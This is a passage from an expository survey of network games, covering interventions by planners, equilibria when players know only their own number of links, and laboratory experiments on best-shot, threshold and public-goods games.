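All these policies depend on information that a planner may not have. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* notes that exact network data can be too expensive to collect, or unavailable because of privacy and commercial secrecy. Galeotti and colleagues show that their ranking of patterns holds even if the planner knows only the distribution of players' incentives, but the planner still has to know the links.

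Jeong, Lim and Shin (2025), in *Robust Intervention in Networks*, assume that the planner knows the average and variance of each player's influence on each other player, but not how the deviations from these averages are related. The planner wants to bring outcomes close to a target and prepares for the worst case, in which the deviations all push in the same harmful direction. Spreading the budget over several players therefore does not make the deviations cancel out.

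This can make a less influential player a better target. Suppose one unit of resources has an average effect of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 if given to A, and an average effect of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 if given to B. Giving two units to B has the same average effect as giving one to A, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. It also uses twice the resources. Jeong and colleagues show in a two-player example that the planner should shift resources to the player whose effect is less uncertain once uncertainty about the more influential player passes a threshold.

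A planner may also see one network without knowing the random process that produced it. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) estimates this process from the observed links. The aim is to extend a method by Francesca Parise and Asuman Ozdaglar that finds good interventions for very large networks when the process is known.

A planner can also set prices by polling the players. Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, study a planner who pays everyone the same price per unit of effort but can set different prices for different activities. In each round, the planner picks one player at random, follows a short walk through that player's neighbourhood, and adjusts the prices according to a local report. The prices converge to those that maximise welfare after allowing for the planner's costs. On a network of 317,080 co-authors of computer science papers,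 this method came close to the maximum, while other distributed methods needed 316 to 1,572 times as many exchanges between pairs of players.

Players might misreport what they want to influence the prices. Zhang and colleagues rely on players' ignorance of the network to discourage this. A player who appears less willing to take part in an activity can gain or lose influence over its price, depending on how much of the player's centrality comes from walks that end at other players. A player who doesn't know the network cannot tell which way to misreport, so the planner has a reason to keep the network private.

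## What changes when players know only their own number of links

In the models so far, players almost always know the whole network. But people often choose before they know whom they will deal with. A student who wants to become a diplomat decides which languages to learn long before meeting any foreign colleagues. Someone considering a vaccine may know roughly how many people they will meet, but not who those people will be. In *Network Games*, Galeotti and colleagues study such choices by assuming that players know their own degree but not the rest of the network.

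### Degrees and beliefs

Each player has beliefs about how many links their neighbours have. In the simplest version, these beliefs are the same for every neighbour and do not depend on the player's own degree. Let f(d) be the probability that a neighbour has degree d. This differs from P(d), the share of all players who have degree d, because a player with many links is a neighbour of many people:

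f(d) = d × P(d) / (average degree).

On the star with four leaves, the hub is one player in five but has half of all link ends, so f(4) and f(1) are both 1/2. The sociologist Scott Feld described this effect, now known as the friendship paradox, in 1991. In an Indian village studied in *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (Jackson, 2016), friends had on average over 40% more links than the average villager.

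A strategy gives an action, or a probability of acting, for each possible degree. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same strategy, so players with the same degree behave alike. At every degree, the strategy is a best response to the others using it.

### In the best-shot game, players with few links contribute

Let q be the probability that a given neighbour contributes. As before, contributing is a best response when the chance that no neighbour contributes is at least c. For a player of degree k, this means

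(1 − q)^k ≥ c.

The left-hand side falls as k rises, so there is a threshold degree. Players below it contribute, players above it free ride, and players at it may randomise.

For example, let c = 0.4 and let a neighbour's degree be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. If only players of degree 1 contributed, q would be 0.25, and a player of degree 2 would want to contribute because 0.75² = 0.56 is above 0.4. If all players of degree 2 contributed too, q would be 0.5, and they would prefer not to because 0.5² = 0.25 is below 0.4. In equilibrium they must therefore be indifferent, so (1 − q)² = 0.4 and q = 0.37, which happens when they contribute with probability 0.47.

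| Degree | Share of players | Chance that no neighbour contributes | Probability of contributing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.63 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.84 |

The game has only one symmetric equilibrium. If players expect a higher chance q that a neighbour contributes, they have less reason to contribute at every degree, so the actual chance falls. The expected and actual chances can therefore match at only one value. Jackson gives this proof for a version in which players also differ in how much they value the good.

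When players know the network, everyone has the good in every pure equilibrium. Here, where they know only their own number of links, about 11% go without it because they free ride and happen to have no contributing neighbour.

The friendship paradox makes this worse. If players were instead matched with random members of the population, almost half of those members would have degree 1 and contribute, so q would be 0.48 and everyone else could free ride. On the network, neighbours tend to have more links and so contribute less. Players of degree 2 therefore contribute more often than they would under random matching, but their expected payoff is 0.60 instead of 0.73. Jackson finds more generally that contributions are higher at each degree but expected payoffs are usually lower.

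### In threshold games, players with many links act

With complements, players with more links have more reason to act, the reverse of the pattern with substitutes. In the threshold game, the payoff from acting is a times the number of active neighbours, minus c. If each neighbour acts with probability p, a player of degree k expects kp active neighbours and acts when kp is at least c/a.

This game can have several symmetric equilibria. The table shows all of them for a = 1, c = 1.2 and the same beliefs about neighbours' degrees as before.

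| Who acts | Chance that a neighbour acts (p) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | Stable |
| Degree 4, and degree 3 with probability 0.6 | 0.40 | Tipping point |
| Degrees 3 and 4 | 0.50 | Stable |
| Degrees 3 and 4, and degree 2 with probability 0.4 | 0.60 | Tipping point |
| Degrees 2, 3 and 4 | 0.75 | Stable |

The last column uses terms from Jackson and Yariv's *Diffusion of Behavior and Equilibrium Properties in Network Games*. After a small disturbance, players return to a stable equilibrium but move away from a tipping point. If players expect p to be 0.59, those with degree 2 do not act, and p falls to 0.50. If they expect 0.61, those with degree 2 act, and p rises to 0.75.

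Jackson and Yariv (2005), in *Diffusion on Social Networks*, derive a formula for the tipping point when players also differ in their costs and benefits. Let x be the chance that a neighbour has adopted a new behaviour. A player of degree d adopts it if

r × g(d) × x ≥ 1,

where r is the player's own ratio of benefit to cost, and g(d) measures how the benefit depends on degree. If g(d) = d, players care about the number of neighbours who adopt, and if g(d) = 1, they care only about the share. Suppose r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and R. As long as x is high enough for some players of every degree to adopt, its value in the next period is 1 − ψ/x, where

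ψ = the sum over d of f(d) / (R × g(d)).

The process is at rest when x(1 − x) = ψ. If ψ is below 1/4, this equation has two solutions:

- the tipping point, (1 − √(1 − 4ψ))/2;
- the stable level of adoption, (1 + √(1 − 4ψ))/2.

For example, let g(d) = d and R = 2, and let neighbours be equally likely to have two or three links. Then ψ is 0.208, the tipping point is 30% and the stable level is 70%. If 35% of neighbours adopt at first, the share rises to 40%, 49%, 57%, 63% and 67% over the next five periods. Growth speeds up, then slows near 70%. If fewer than 30% adopt at first, adoption falls to zero.

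This calculation gives every player the same average share of adopting neighbours, although actual neighbourhoods differ. Games of incomplete information lead to similar equations, because players who know only their own number of links must also rely on averages. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* notes this similarity for threshold games.

### When behaviour and payoffs follow degree

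Galeotti and colleagues extend these patterns to games with many possible actions. They assume that gaining a neighbour who takes the lowest action, 0, doesn't change a player's payoff. This assumption holds in the best-shot game and in threshold games based on the number of active neighbours.

If neighbours' degrees are independent, actions never fall with degree in any symmetric equilibrium of a game with strict complements, and never rise with degree under strict substitutes. A player of degree k + 1 is in the same position as one of degree k, but with an extra neighbour, whose action can only strengthen the player's incentive to choose a higher action under complements and only weaken it under substitutes.

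In both kinds of game, players with more links also earn at least as much as those with fewer, provided that neighbours' higher actions never hurt them. A player of degree k + 1 can copy a player of degree k and do at least as well, because the extra neighbour does no harm. In the best-shot example, the best-connected players earn the most and contribute nothing. In the highest equilibrium of the threshold example, expected payoffs rise from 0 at degree 1 to 1.8 at degree 4, although the best-connected players all bear the cost of acting. If neighbours' higher actions are harmful, having more links lowers payoffs.

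In many networks, neighbours' degrees are not independent. Galeotti and colleagues cite a 2003 survey in which Mark Newman reports that well-connected scientists tend to write papers with each other, and that film actors show the same pattern. But on the internet, routers with many connections tend to connect to routers with few.

An equilibrium in which actions consistently rise or fall with degree still exists if the correlation between neighbours' degrees has the right sign. With complements, players with more links must expect their neighbours to have at least as many links as the neighbours of players with fewer links. With substitutes, they must expect their neighbours to have no more links than the neighbours of players with fewer links. Either way, the correlation strengthens the effect of having more neighbours. The results on payoffs also hold in these equilibria.

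In other equilibria, action may not increase with degree. Suppose acting is worthwhile only if at least one neighbour acts, and players are linked only to others of the same degree. Players of each degree can then all act or all do nothing, whatever players of other degrees do, so with four different degrees there are 16 pure symmetric equilibria.

If the degrees of linked players are correlated in the wrong way, there may be no equilibrium in which actions consistently rise or fall with degree. Galeotti and colleagues give an example with complements in which players with one link are connected to well-connected players, while those with two links are connected only to each other. If the first two groups are small and the well-connected players have enough links, players with one link always do more than players with two.

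The results can also change when players care about the average of their neighbours' actions. This average varies less when a player has more neighbours. If the benefit from acting rises with the average at a decreasing rate, less variation makes acting more attractive, so players with more links have more reason to act. If the benefit rises at an increasing rate, these players have less reason to act.

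### What a denser network does

In the best-shot game, a denser network raises the threshold degree or leaves it unchanged, but lowers the chance that a neighbour contributes. Suppose neighbours in the earlier example are now equally likely to have 2, 3, 4 or 5 links, instead of 1 to 4. Players of degree 2 now contribute for certain, and those of degree 3 contribute with probability 0.05. But q, the chance that a neighbour contributes, falls from 0.37 to 0.26 because neighbours have more links and are more likely to free ride.

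The extra links raise the average degree from 1.9 to 3.1 but slightly lower the average payoff, from 0.652 to 0.649. For a player who has four links both before and after the change, the expected payoff falls from 0.84 to 0.71.

"Denser" here means that neighbours tend to have more links, which is not always the case when players in general have more links. Galeotti and colleagues compare a population in which half the players have 2 links and half have 10 with one in which half have 8 and half have 10. Players have more links in the second population, but the chance that a neighbour has 10 links falls from 5/6 to 5/9, because players with 8 links are neighbours of far more people than players with 2 links are.

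With complements, a denser network makes higher equilibria possible. If neighbours in the threshold example have 2 to 5 links instead of 1 to 4, it becomes an equilibrium for everybody to act. The tipping point that players must pass to reach the highest equilibrium also falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

In Jackson and Yariv's model, the effect of extra links depends on g(d). Suppose g(d) = d and R = 2, as before, but neighbours are equally likely to have three or four links instead of two or three. The tipping point falls from 30% to 18%, and the stable level rises from 70% to 82%. If players care only about the share of neighbours who adopt, extra links change neither number. If g(d) falls as d rises, extra links raise the tipping point and lower the stable level.

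Inequality in degrees can matter too. When g(d) = d, the tipping point depends only on the average degree, however unequal the degrees are. When g(d) rises more slowly, as √d does, making degrees more unequal around the same average lowers the tipping point. When it rises faster, as d² does, more inequality raises it. (Jackson and Yariv's proposition states these last two effects the other way round, but the directions given here follow from their formula for ψ.)

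### Does ignorance leave only one equilibrium?

Galeotti and colleagues argue that many of the equilibria disappear when players know little about the network, because they cannot base their choices on its details. This is true of the best-shot game with independent degrees, but the threshold game above still has three stable equilibria.

Even in the best-shot game, the single equilibrium is due partly to the symmetry requirement, not just to players' limited information. On a network where everyone has d neighbours, the only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one described earlier, in which (1 − q)^d = c. On a complete network, this is also the only symmetric equilibrium when players know all the links. Symmetry rules out the pure equilibria because they require players in identical positions to behave differently.

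The star is a better test of how not knowing the network affects equilibrium. If players know the network, there are two pure equilibria even when all leaves must behave alike. If they know only their own degree and believe that each neighbour is equally likely to have one link or four, there is only one equilibrium. With c = 0.4, the leaves contribute and the hub free rides.

Welfare is lower in this outcome, at 3.4, than when only the hub contributes, at 4.6. Welfare is also lower in the two five-leaf stars whose hubs are linked. If players' beliefs match the share of link ends at each degree, all ten leaves contribute and welfare is 8, compared with 9.6 in the best equilibrium under full knowledge.

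The result also depends on players' beliefs. On an actual star, a leaf's only neighbour is the hub, and all the hub's neighbours are leaves. If players know this, both equilibria exist again. Galeotti and colleagues' uniqueness theorem allows for correlated degrees of this kind, but it covers only equilibria in which players with more links are no more likely to contribute. It therefore does not rule out the equilibrium in which only the hub contributes.

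Global games have been criticized because the equilibrium they select depends on the exact form of uncertainty about payoffs. Galeotti and colleagues see uncertainty about links as a natural assumption that avoids this criticism, but the star shows that the form of uncertainty about links can matter too.

### When players know more about their neighbours

Players may know how many links each neighbour has, as when a researcher choosing software knows roughly how many co-authors each of their own co-authors has. Galeotti and colleagues show that if degrees are independent, games with complements still have an equilibrium in which players do more if they have more neighbours and those neighbours have more links. Games with substitutes still have one in which players do less if they have more neighbours and those neighbours have fewer links.

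But this extra knowledge can also create equilibria that do not follow this pattern. In one example, players have one or two links, and acting is worthwhile if at least one neighbour acts. In equilibrium, two players linked only to each other can both act while everyone else does nothing. Some players with one link therefore act, but no player with two links does.

The best-shot game can also break the pattern. Let c = 0.4, and let neighbours be equally likely to have one or two links. If players know only their own degree, those with one link contribute and those with two free ride. If they also know their neighbours' degrees, there is another equilibrium:

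- A player with one link free rides if their neighbour has two links.
- A player with two links contributes if at least one neighbour has only one link, and otherwise free rides.
- Two players who are linked only to each other each contribute with probability 0.6.

A player with one link whose neighbour has two can be sure that this neighbour contributes. The neighbour knows that this player will free ride. If the neighbour's other neighbour has two links, that person contributes half the time. The chance that nobody else contributes is then 50%, which is above c, so the neighbour contributes. A player whose two neighbours both have two links faces only a 25% chance that neither contributes, and so free rides.

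### Continuous effort and later models

Limited knowledge also changes behaviour when effort is continuous. Jackson solves the game with complements for players who know only their degree. In the notation used earlier, a player of degree d chooses

1 + βd / (1 − βm),

where m is the average degree of a neighbour. On the four-leaf star, m is 2.5. With β = 0.2, the hub's effort is 2.6 and each leaf's is 1.4, compared with 2.14 and 1.43 when players know the network. The hub works harder because it believes that each neighbour could be another hub.

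In *Seeing the forest for the trees?* (2018), players know the strength of only their own links. Their efforts therefore depend on their actual links to neighbours and on the average pattern of links beyond those neighbours. If players knew the full network, their efforts would depend on every actual walk through it.

*Graphon games* (2018) gives each player a type, such as a location, which determines how likely they are to be linked to a player of any given type. Players know their own type but not which links will form. If best responses are linear, as above, this game's symmetric equilibrium is exactly the equilibrium of a game with a continuum of players, in which these probabilities replace the links.

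Players may also know who their neighbours are and use this to work out more about the network. *Games Under Network Uncertainty* (Chaudhuri, Sarangi and Tzavellas, 2023) studies players with this kind of local information. A later version, written with Matthew Jackson, lets players draw inferences about the rest of the network from their direct links and, in some cases, their indirect ones.

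## What people do in laboratory network games

In a laboratory, experimenters can choose the links and payoffs, work out the equilibria in advance and see which ones people play. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) did this for both kinds of game in *Experimental Games on Networks*, with 580 participants who each played 40 paid rounds.

In their best-shot game, a player gets 100 points if they or a neighbour contribute, and contributing costs 50. In their threshold game, a player who does nothing gets 50 points. A player who acts gets 33.33 points for each active neighbour, so acting pays only with at least two. The first experiment used three networks of five players, A to E:

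- a line, with the players in alphabetical order;
- a triangle network, which adds a link between B and D, so that B, C and D form a triangle;
- a branched network, which has the link between B and D but not the one between C and D.

In each round, the computer drew groups of five from a fixed pool of ten people and gave them new positions, which made it hard to take turns or punish one another.

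### The cheap equilibrium or the stable one

Each of these networks has best-shot equilibria with two contributors, where welfare is 400 points, and others with three, where it is 350. Even when players knew the whole network, they moved towards the three-contributor equilibrium in which A, C and E contribute, and they did so on every network. Overall, 87.6% of choices matched this equilibrium. All five members of a group matched it 37% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 68% in the last 20.

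| Network | A contributes | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 91% | 15% | 67% | 17% | 94% |
| Triangle network | 95% | 9% | 68% | 11% | 91% |
| Branched network | 93% | 5% | 94% | 18% | 92% |

This fits Boncinelli and Pin's prediction that the equilibria with the most contributors persist when players sometimes stop contributing by mistake. Charness and colleagues add that a mistake in the equilibrium with the most contributors usually hurts only the player who makes it. But if only B and E contribute on the triangle network, a mistake by B also leaves A and C without the good.

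However, the prediction needs mistaken stops to be more likely than mistaken starts, and the data do not show this. A, C and E failed to contribute 12.4% of the time, while B and D contributed 12.5% of the time. This comparison is rough, because some of these choices may have been attempts to reach another equilibrium. If both mistakes are equally likely, every equilibrium is stochastically stable.

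The number of contributors also can't explain the result on the branched network, where people rarely played another equilibrium in which A, C and D contribute. Charness and colleagues suggest that players may have preferred the outcome that looked more symmetric on the screen, or the less risky one.

A simpler possibility is that players with one link contribute first, because they have the least chance to free ride. On the line, A and E would then contribute, B and D would free ride, and C would have to contribute too. C did learn more slowly than the others, with a contribution rate on the line that rose from 53% in the first 20 rounds to 81% in the last 20. On the branched network, the only players with one link are A, C and E.

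### The greatest equilibrium under complements

In the threshold game, the line and the branched network each have only one equilibrium, in which nobody acts, and 96% of choices matched it. On the triangle network, B, C and D act in the greatest equilibrium. Each then gets 66.67 points instead of the 50 from not acting, but a player who acts alone gets nothing. Acting gives at least as many points on average as not acting only if each of the other two acts at least 75% of the time.

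B, C and D acted 74% of the time. Three of the four pools of ten people mostly settled on the greatest equilibrium, with activity of about 85% in the last ten rounds. In the fourth pool, activity fell to 11%.

A second experiment tested the same prediction on three new networks. The table shows how many pools reached the greatest equilibrium on each.

| Network | Players who act in the greatest equilibrium | Pools that reached it |
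|---|---|---|
| Cycle of four with one diagonal, plus a player attached to one corner | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Triangle with a tail of two players | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Cycle of four, plus a player attached to one corner | 4 | 2 of 4 |

Charness and colleagues attribute part of the difference to clustering, the tendency of a player's neighbours to be neighbours of each other. The last two networks have five links each, but only one contains a triangle. The design does not isolate clustering, though, because four players have to act together on the cycle and only three on the triangle. The difference between the two networks was also observed in only one subject pool.

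Players also responded to links that were worth nothing. In the network with a diagonal, two players each needed the same two neighbours to act, but one also had a link to a player who never acted. The player with the extra link acted 93% of the time, and the other 76%.

Charness and colleagues describe a 1998 coordination experiment by Claudia Keser, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Siegfried Berninghaus in which small closed groups also did well. Everyone had two neighbours. People in separate groups of three quickly reached the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, while people on a circle of eight ended up in the risk-dominant one. This agrees with Morris's theory, in which a risk-dominant action can spread along a line but cannot enter a closed group. But in a later laboratory game with a safe action and a risky but better one, people coordinated on the better outcome no more often on a highly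 clustered network than on a random one.

### Playing with only partial knowledge of the links

In other sessions, players knew only their own number of links and the probability that they were on the triangle network. If the network was not the triangle, it was equally likely to be the line or the branched network. These sessions tested the degree thresholds of Galeotti and colleagues, under which players with many links free ride in the best-shot game and act in the threshold game.

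| Game | Chance of the triangle network | Who acts in equilibrium | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | 20% | Players with one link | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Best-shot | 80% | Players with one or two links | 93% | 60% | 10% |
| Threshold | 20% | Nobody | 2% | 18% | 44% |
| Threshold | 80% | Nobody, or players with two or three links | 2% | 31% | 51% |

The best-shot results support the theory well. Players with more links contributed less, and those with two links contributed much more often when the triangle network was likely, as predicted. Most departures from equilibrium came from players with two links, who lost the least by making mistakes. If everyone else plays the equilibrium, a player with two links loses about 17 points on average by choosing wrongly, while the others lose 36 to 50. We would expect this pattern if people make more errors when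 less is at stake.

In the threshold game, players with more links acted more often, but their activity declined over time. With an 80% chance of the triangle network, activity in the last ten rounds fell to 4% among players with two links and 15% among those with three. Players moved towards the least equilibrium even though the greatest one was available.

Charness and colleagues then raised the chance of the triangle network to 95%. If everyone played the greatest equilibrium, a player would lose points in only about one round in 40. The table gives their estimates of activity in the last round.

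| Chance of the triangle network | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1% |
| 95% | 42% | 39% |
| Certain | 75% | 69% |

They conclude that even slight uncertainty can undermine coordination. The pool-level evidence is thin, since two of the four pools stopped acting at 95%, compared with one in four under certainty. Players who were certain of the network also knew their exact position in it, which may have helped them.

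A third experiment showed that larger groups can sustain the greatest equilibrium without knowing everyone's position. In it, 180 people played threshold games on 20-person networks, with three groups for each network. Players saw the network but knew only their own number of links. In the greatest equilibrium of these games, everyone with at least two links acts.

| Network of 20 | Two links | Three links | Four links |
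|---|---|---|---|
| 20 links, no triangles | 25% | 61% | 81% |
| 27 links, no triangles | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 27 links, with triangles | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Seven extra links changed behavior substantially, although the equilibria were the same. On the network with 20 links, activity declined sharply in two of the three groups. Triangles had no significant effect, perhaps because activity was already close to its maximum without them.

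### Public goods with continuous effort

People find it much harder to reach an equilibrium when they can choose any level of effort. Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested Bramoullé and Kranton's public goods game with 300 people on the six connected networks of four players. Players chose an effort between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. They kept the same group and position for 20 rounds and saw everyone's effort and payoff after each round. The table leaves out the first five rounds, which the analysis treats as practice.

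| Network | Exact equilibrium | Equilibrium within 0.1 | Average payoff | Average payoff in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4.7% | 5.8% | 34.4 | 41.0 |
| Line | 0.5% | 2.1% | 34.2 | 39.3 |
| Triangle with a fourth player attached | 1.3% | 3.4% | 36.8 | 41.0 |
| Cycle | 0.4% | 1.8% | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Cycle with one diagonal | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.0 | 46.6 |
| Complete | 5.4% | 16.0% | 41.0 | 41.0 |

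These rates are low partly because all four players have to choose correctly at once. Individual players did better, with 17% of efforts exactly matching the best response to the neighbours' efforts and 31% falling within 0.1 of it.

The star gives the clearest test of whether people choose the equilibrium with the higher average payoff or the stable one. The average payoff is 41.0 if only the hub contributes and 35.5 if only the leaves do. Every group on the star that reached an equilibrium reached the one in which the leaves contribute, and none came even within 0.1 of the hub's equilibrium. On average, though, the hub's and leaves' efforts differed much less than in equilibrium, at 0.34 for the hub and 0.56 for each leaf.

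Groups seldom stayed in an equilibrium. They held an exact one for at least three consecutive rounds only five times, four on the star and one on the cycle with a diagonal. Each time, the equilibrium passed the two-neighbour stability test, so the test predicts well where groups settle but doesn't predict whether they will.

### Does fairness select the equilibrium?

*Social preferences on networks* (Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2024) studies whether concern about other people's payoffs could explain which equilibrium a group chooses. In its model, players may dislike inequality, care about others or want to come out ahead.

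Players who dislike inequality can still end up with unequal payoffs in this model. Suppose that everyone on a star has a mild dislike of inequality and only the hub contributes. The hub earns less than the leaves, so it cuts its effort slightly, and the equilibrium unravels as it would after a small mistake. The equilibrium in which only the leaves contribute survives small cuts, so the players' dislike of inequality favours the equilibrium in which the hub earns the most. On a complete network, the same dislike leads players to share the effort equally.

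In one experiment, players could continuously adjust their efforts and see one another's before making the choices that counted for payment. Most efforts were close to the equilibria of the original game, and payoffs were no more equal or efficient than selfish players would achieve. But groups whose members had compatible preferences, such as a shared dislike of inequality, reached the predicted equilibria more often and settled sooner.

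Rezaei and colleagues point out that earlier experiments relied heavily on asymmetric networks, where fairness and the other theories of equilibrium selection predict the same outcome. On the star, for example, fairness and stability both favor the equilibrium in which the leaves contribute, so finding that people play it cannot show which explanation is right.

### Effort on larger networks

*Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether effort follows Bonacich centrality. The experiment used networks of 25 players and linear best responses, with β or δ equal to 0.1 and an effort of 10 for a player without neighbours. Eight groups played each version for 40 rounds, and players changed positions every round.

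One network had five core players, each linked to the other four and to four outer players who had no other links. With complements, each core player should choose 25 and each outer player 12.5. With substitutes, each core player should choose 4.4 and each outer player 9.6. The other network had random links, and each player had a different centrality.

Players with many links did more under complements and less under substitutes, as predicted, but the differences between players were smaller than in equilibrium. These differences fell further short of the prediction on the random network, where the best choice was harder to work out. Average earnings were below the equilibrium level in three of the four versions.

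A wish to raise everyone's payoff does not explain these results. In this game, a neighbour's effort helps a player under complements and hurts them under substitutes, so people who cared about total payoffs would work more than predicted under complements and less under substitutes. On the core network, players tended to do the opposite. Choi and colleagues found a better fit with a model in which people imitate successful players whose positions resemble their own. Players in this experiment saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round, which made imitation easy.

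### Risk and repeated play

A player's general attitude to risk seems to matter little. Charness and colleagues found that it had almost no significant effect on whether people acted. Rosenkranz and Weitzel measured it with lottery choices and a personality questionnaire, and neither predicted effort. However, the risk that others will fail to act does seem to matter, based on the threshold games with an uncertain network.

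Repeated play had a clearer effect in Rosenkranz and Weitzel's experiment. On the complete network, average payoffs fell from above 50 in the first round to below 35 in the last, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 41. In the last five rounds, players with more than one link cut their efforts sharply, while players with one link did not. The same pattern appeared in games of 40 rounds, so the cuts seem to depend on the approaching end of the game rather than on how long people have played, and random errors alone would not produce them.

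Cooperation above the equilibrium level may also depend on the network being simple. In an online experiment with complements, players on a circle maintained efforts that earned them more than the equilibrium payoff, but on irregular networks of 15 and 21 players, play moved to the equilibrium.

Groups can behave very differently even when a game has only one equilibrium. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of five. The experimenters doubled all contributions and divided them equally, so each unit returned only 0.4 units to the person who gave it. A selfish player would contribute nothing, yet contributions stayed high in some groups and low in others. The researchers also mapped friendships in each village, but these did not determine who benefited from a contribution,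 so the experiment does not test free riding between neighbours on a network.

People do not always play the equilibrium. *Network Effects on Strategic Interactions* (Zhang and Du, 2017) tested both kinds of game and found that people did not follow the theoretical equilibrium.

### From the laboratory to the field

The networks in these experiments had between 4 and 25 players, while a village or a phone market can have thousands. Participants with a few neighbours and a payoff table can work out a best response, but a farmer has to guess what a neighbour's trial is worth.

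The experimenters also imposed the links, whereas people outside the laboratory can look for a neighbour who contributes or drop one who does not. In *Individual Search and Social Networks* (Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2013), players chose both their links and how much to invest in information. When links were cheaper, players formed denser networks and information gathering was spread across more people. Results for fixed links may therefore not hold when links can change.

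Field studies can follow real decisions over several years, with links that people chose and much more at stake than in a laboratory. Rosenkranz and Weitzel cite Foster and Rosenzweig's work on Indian farmers as evidence of free riding, because farmers experimented less when their neighbours experimented more. Björkegren's phone records from Rwanda cover far more people than a laboratory experiment could.

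Such data make it harder to tell why neighbours behave as they do. Two friends may both buy phones because each makes the other's phone more useful, or because they have similar incomes and live near the same shop. Similarity between neighbours can therefore look like strategic complements. It is less likely to make them choose opposite actions, but they may do so for reasons other than free riding. For example, a wealthy farmer may try a new seed that a poorer neighbour cannot afford.

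Giving the seed to randomly chosen farmers would separate influence from similarity. But it would not show whether the farmers were in equilibrium, because that depends on each farmer's costs and benefits, which researchers usually have to estimate. If nobody in a village adopts the seed, adoption may be unprofitable for everyone, or the village may be in the least equilibrium when a better one exists.
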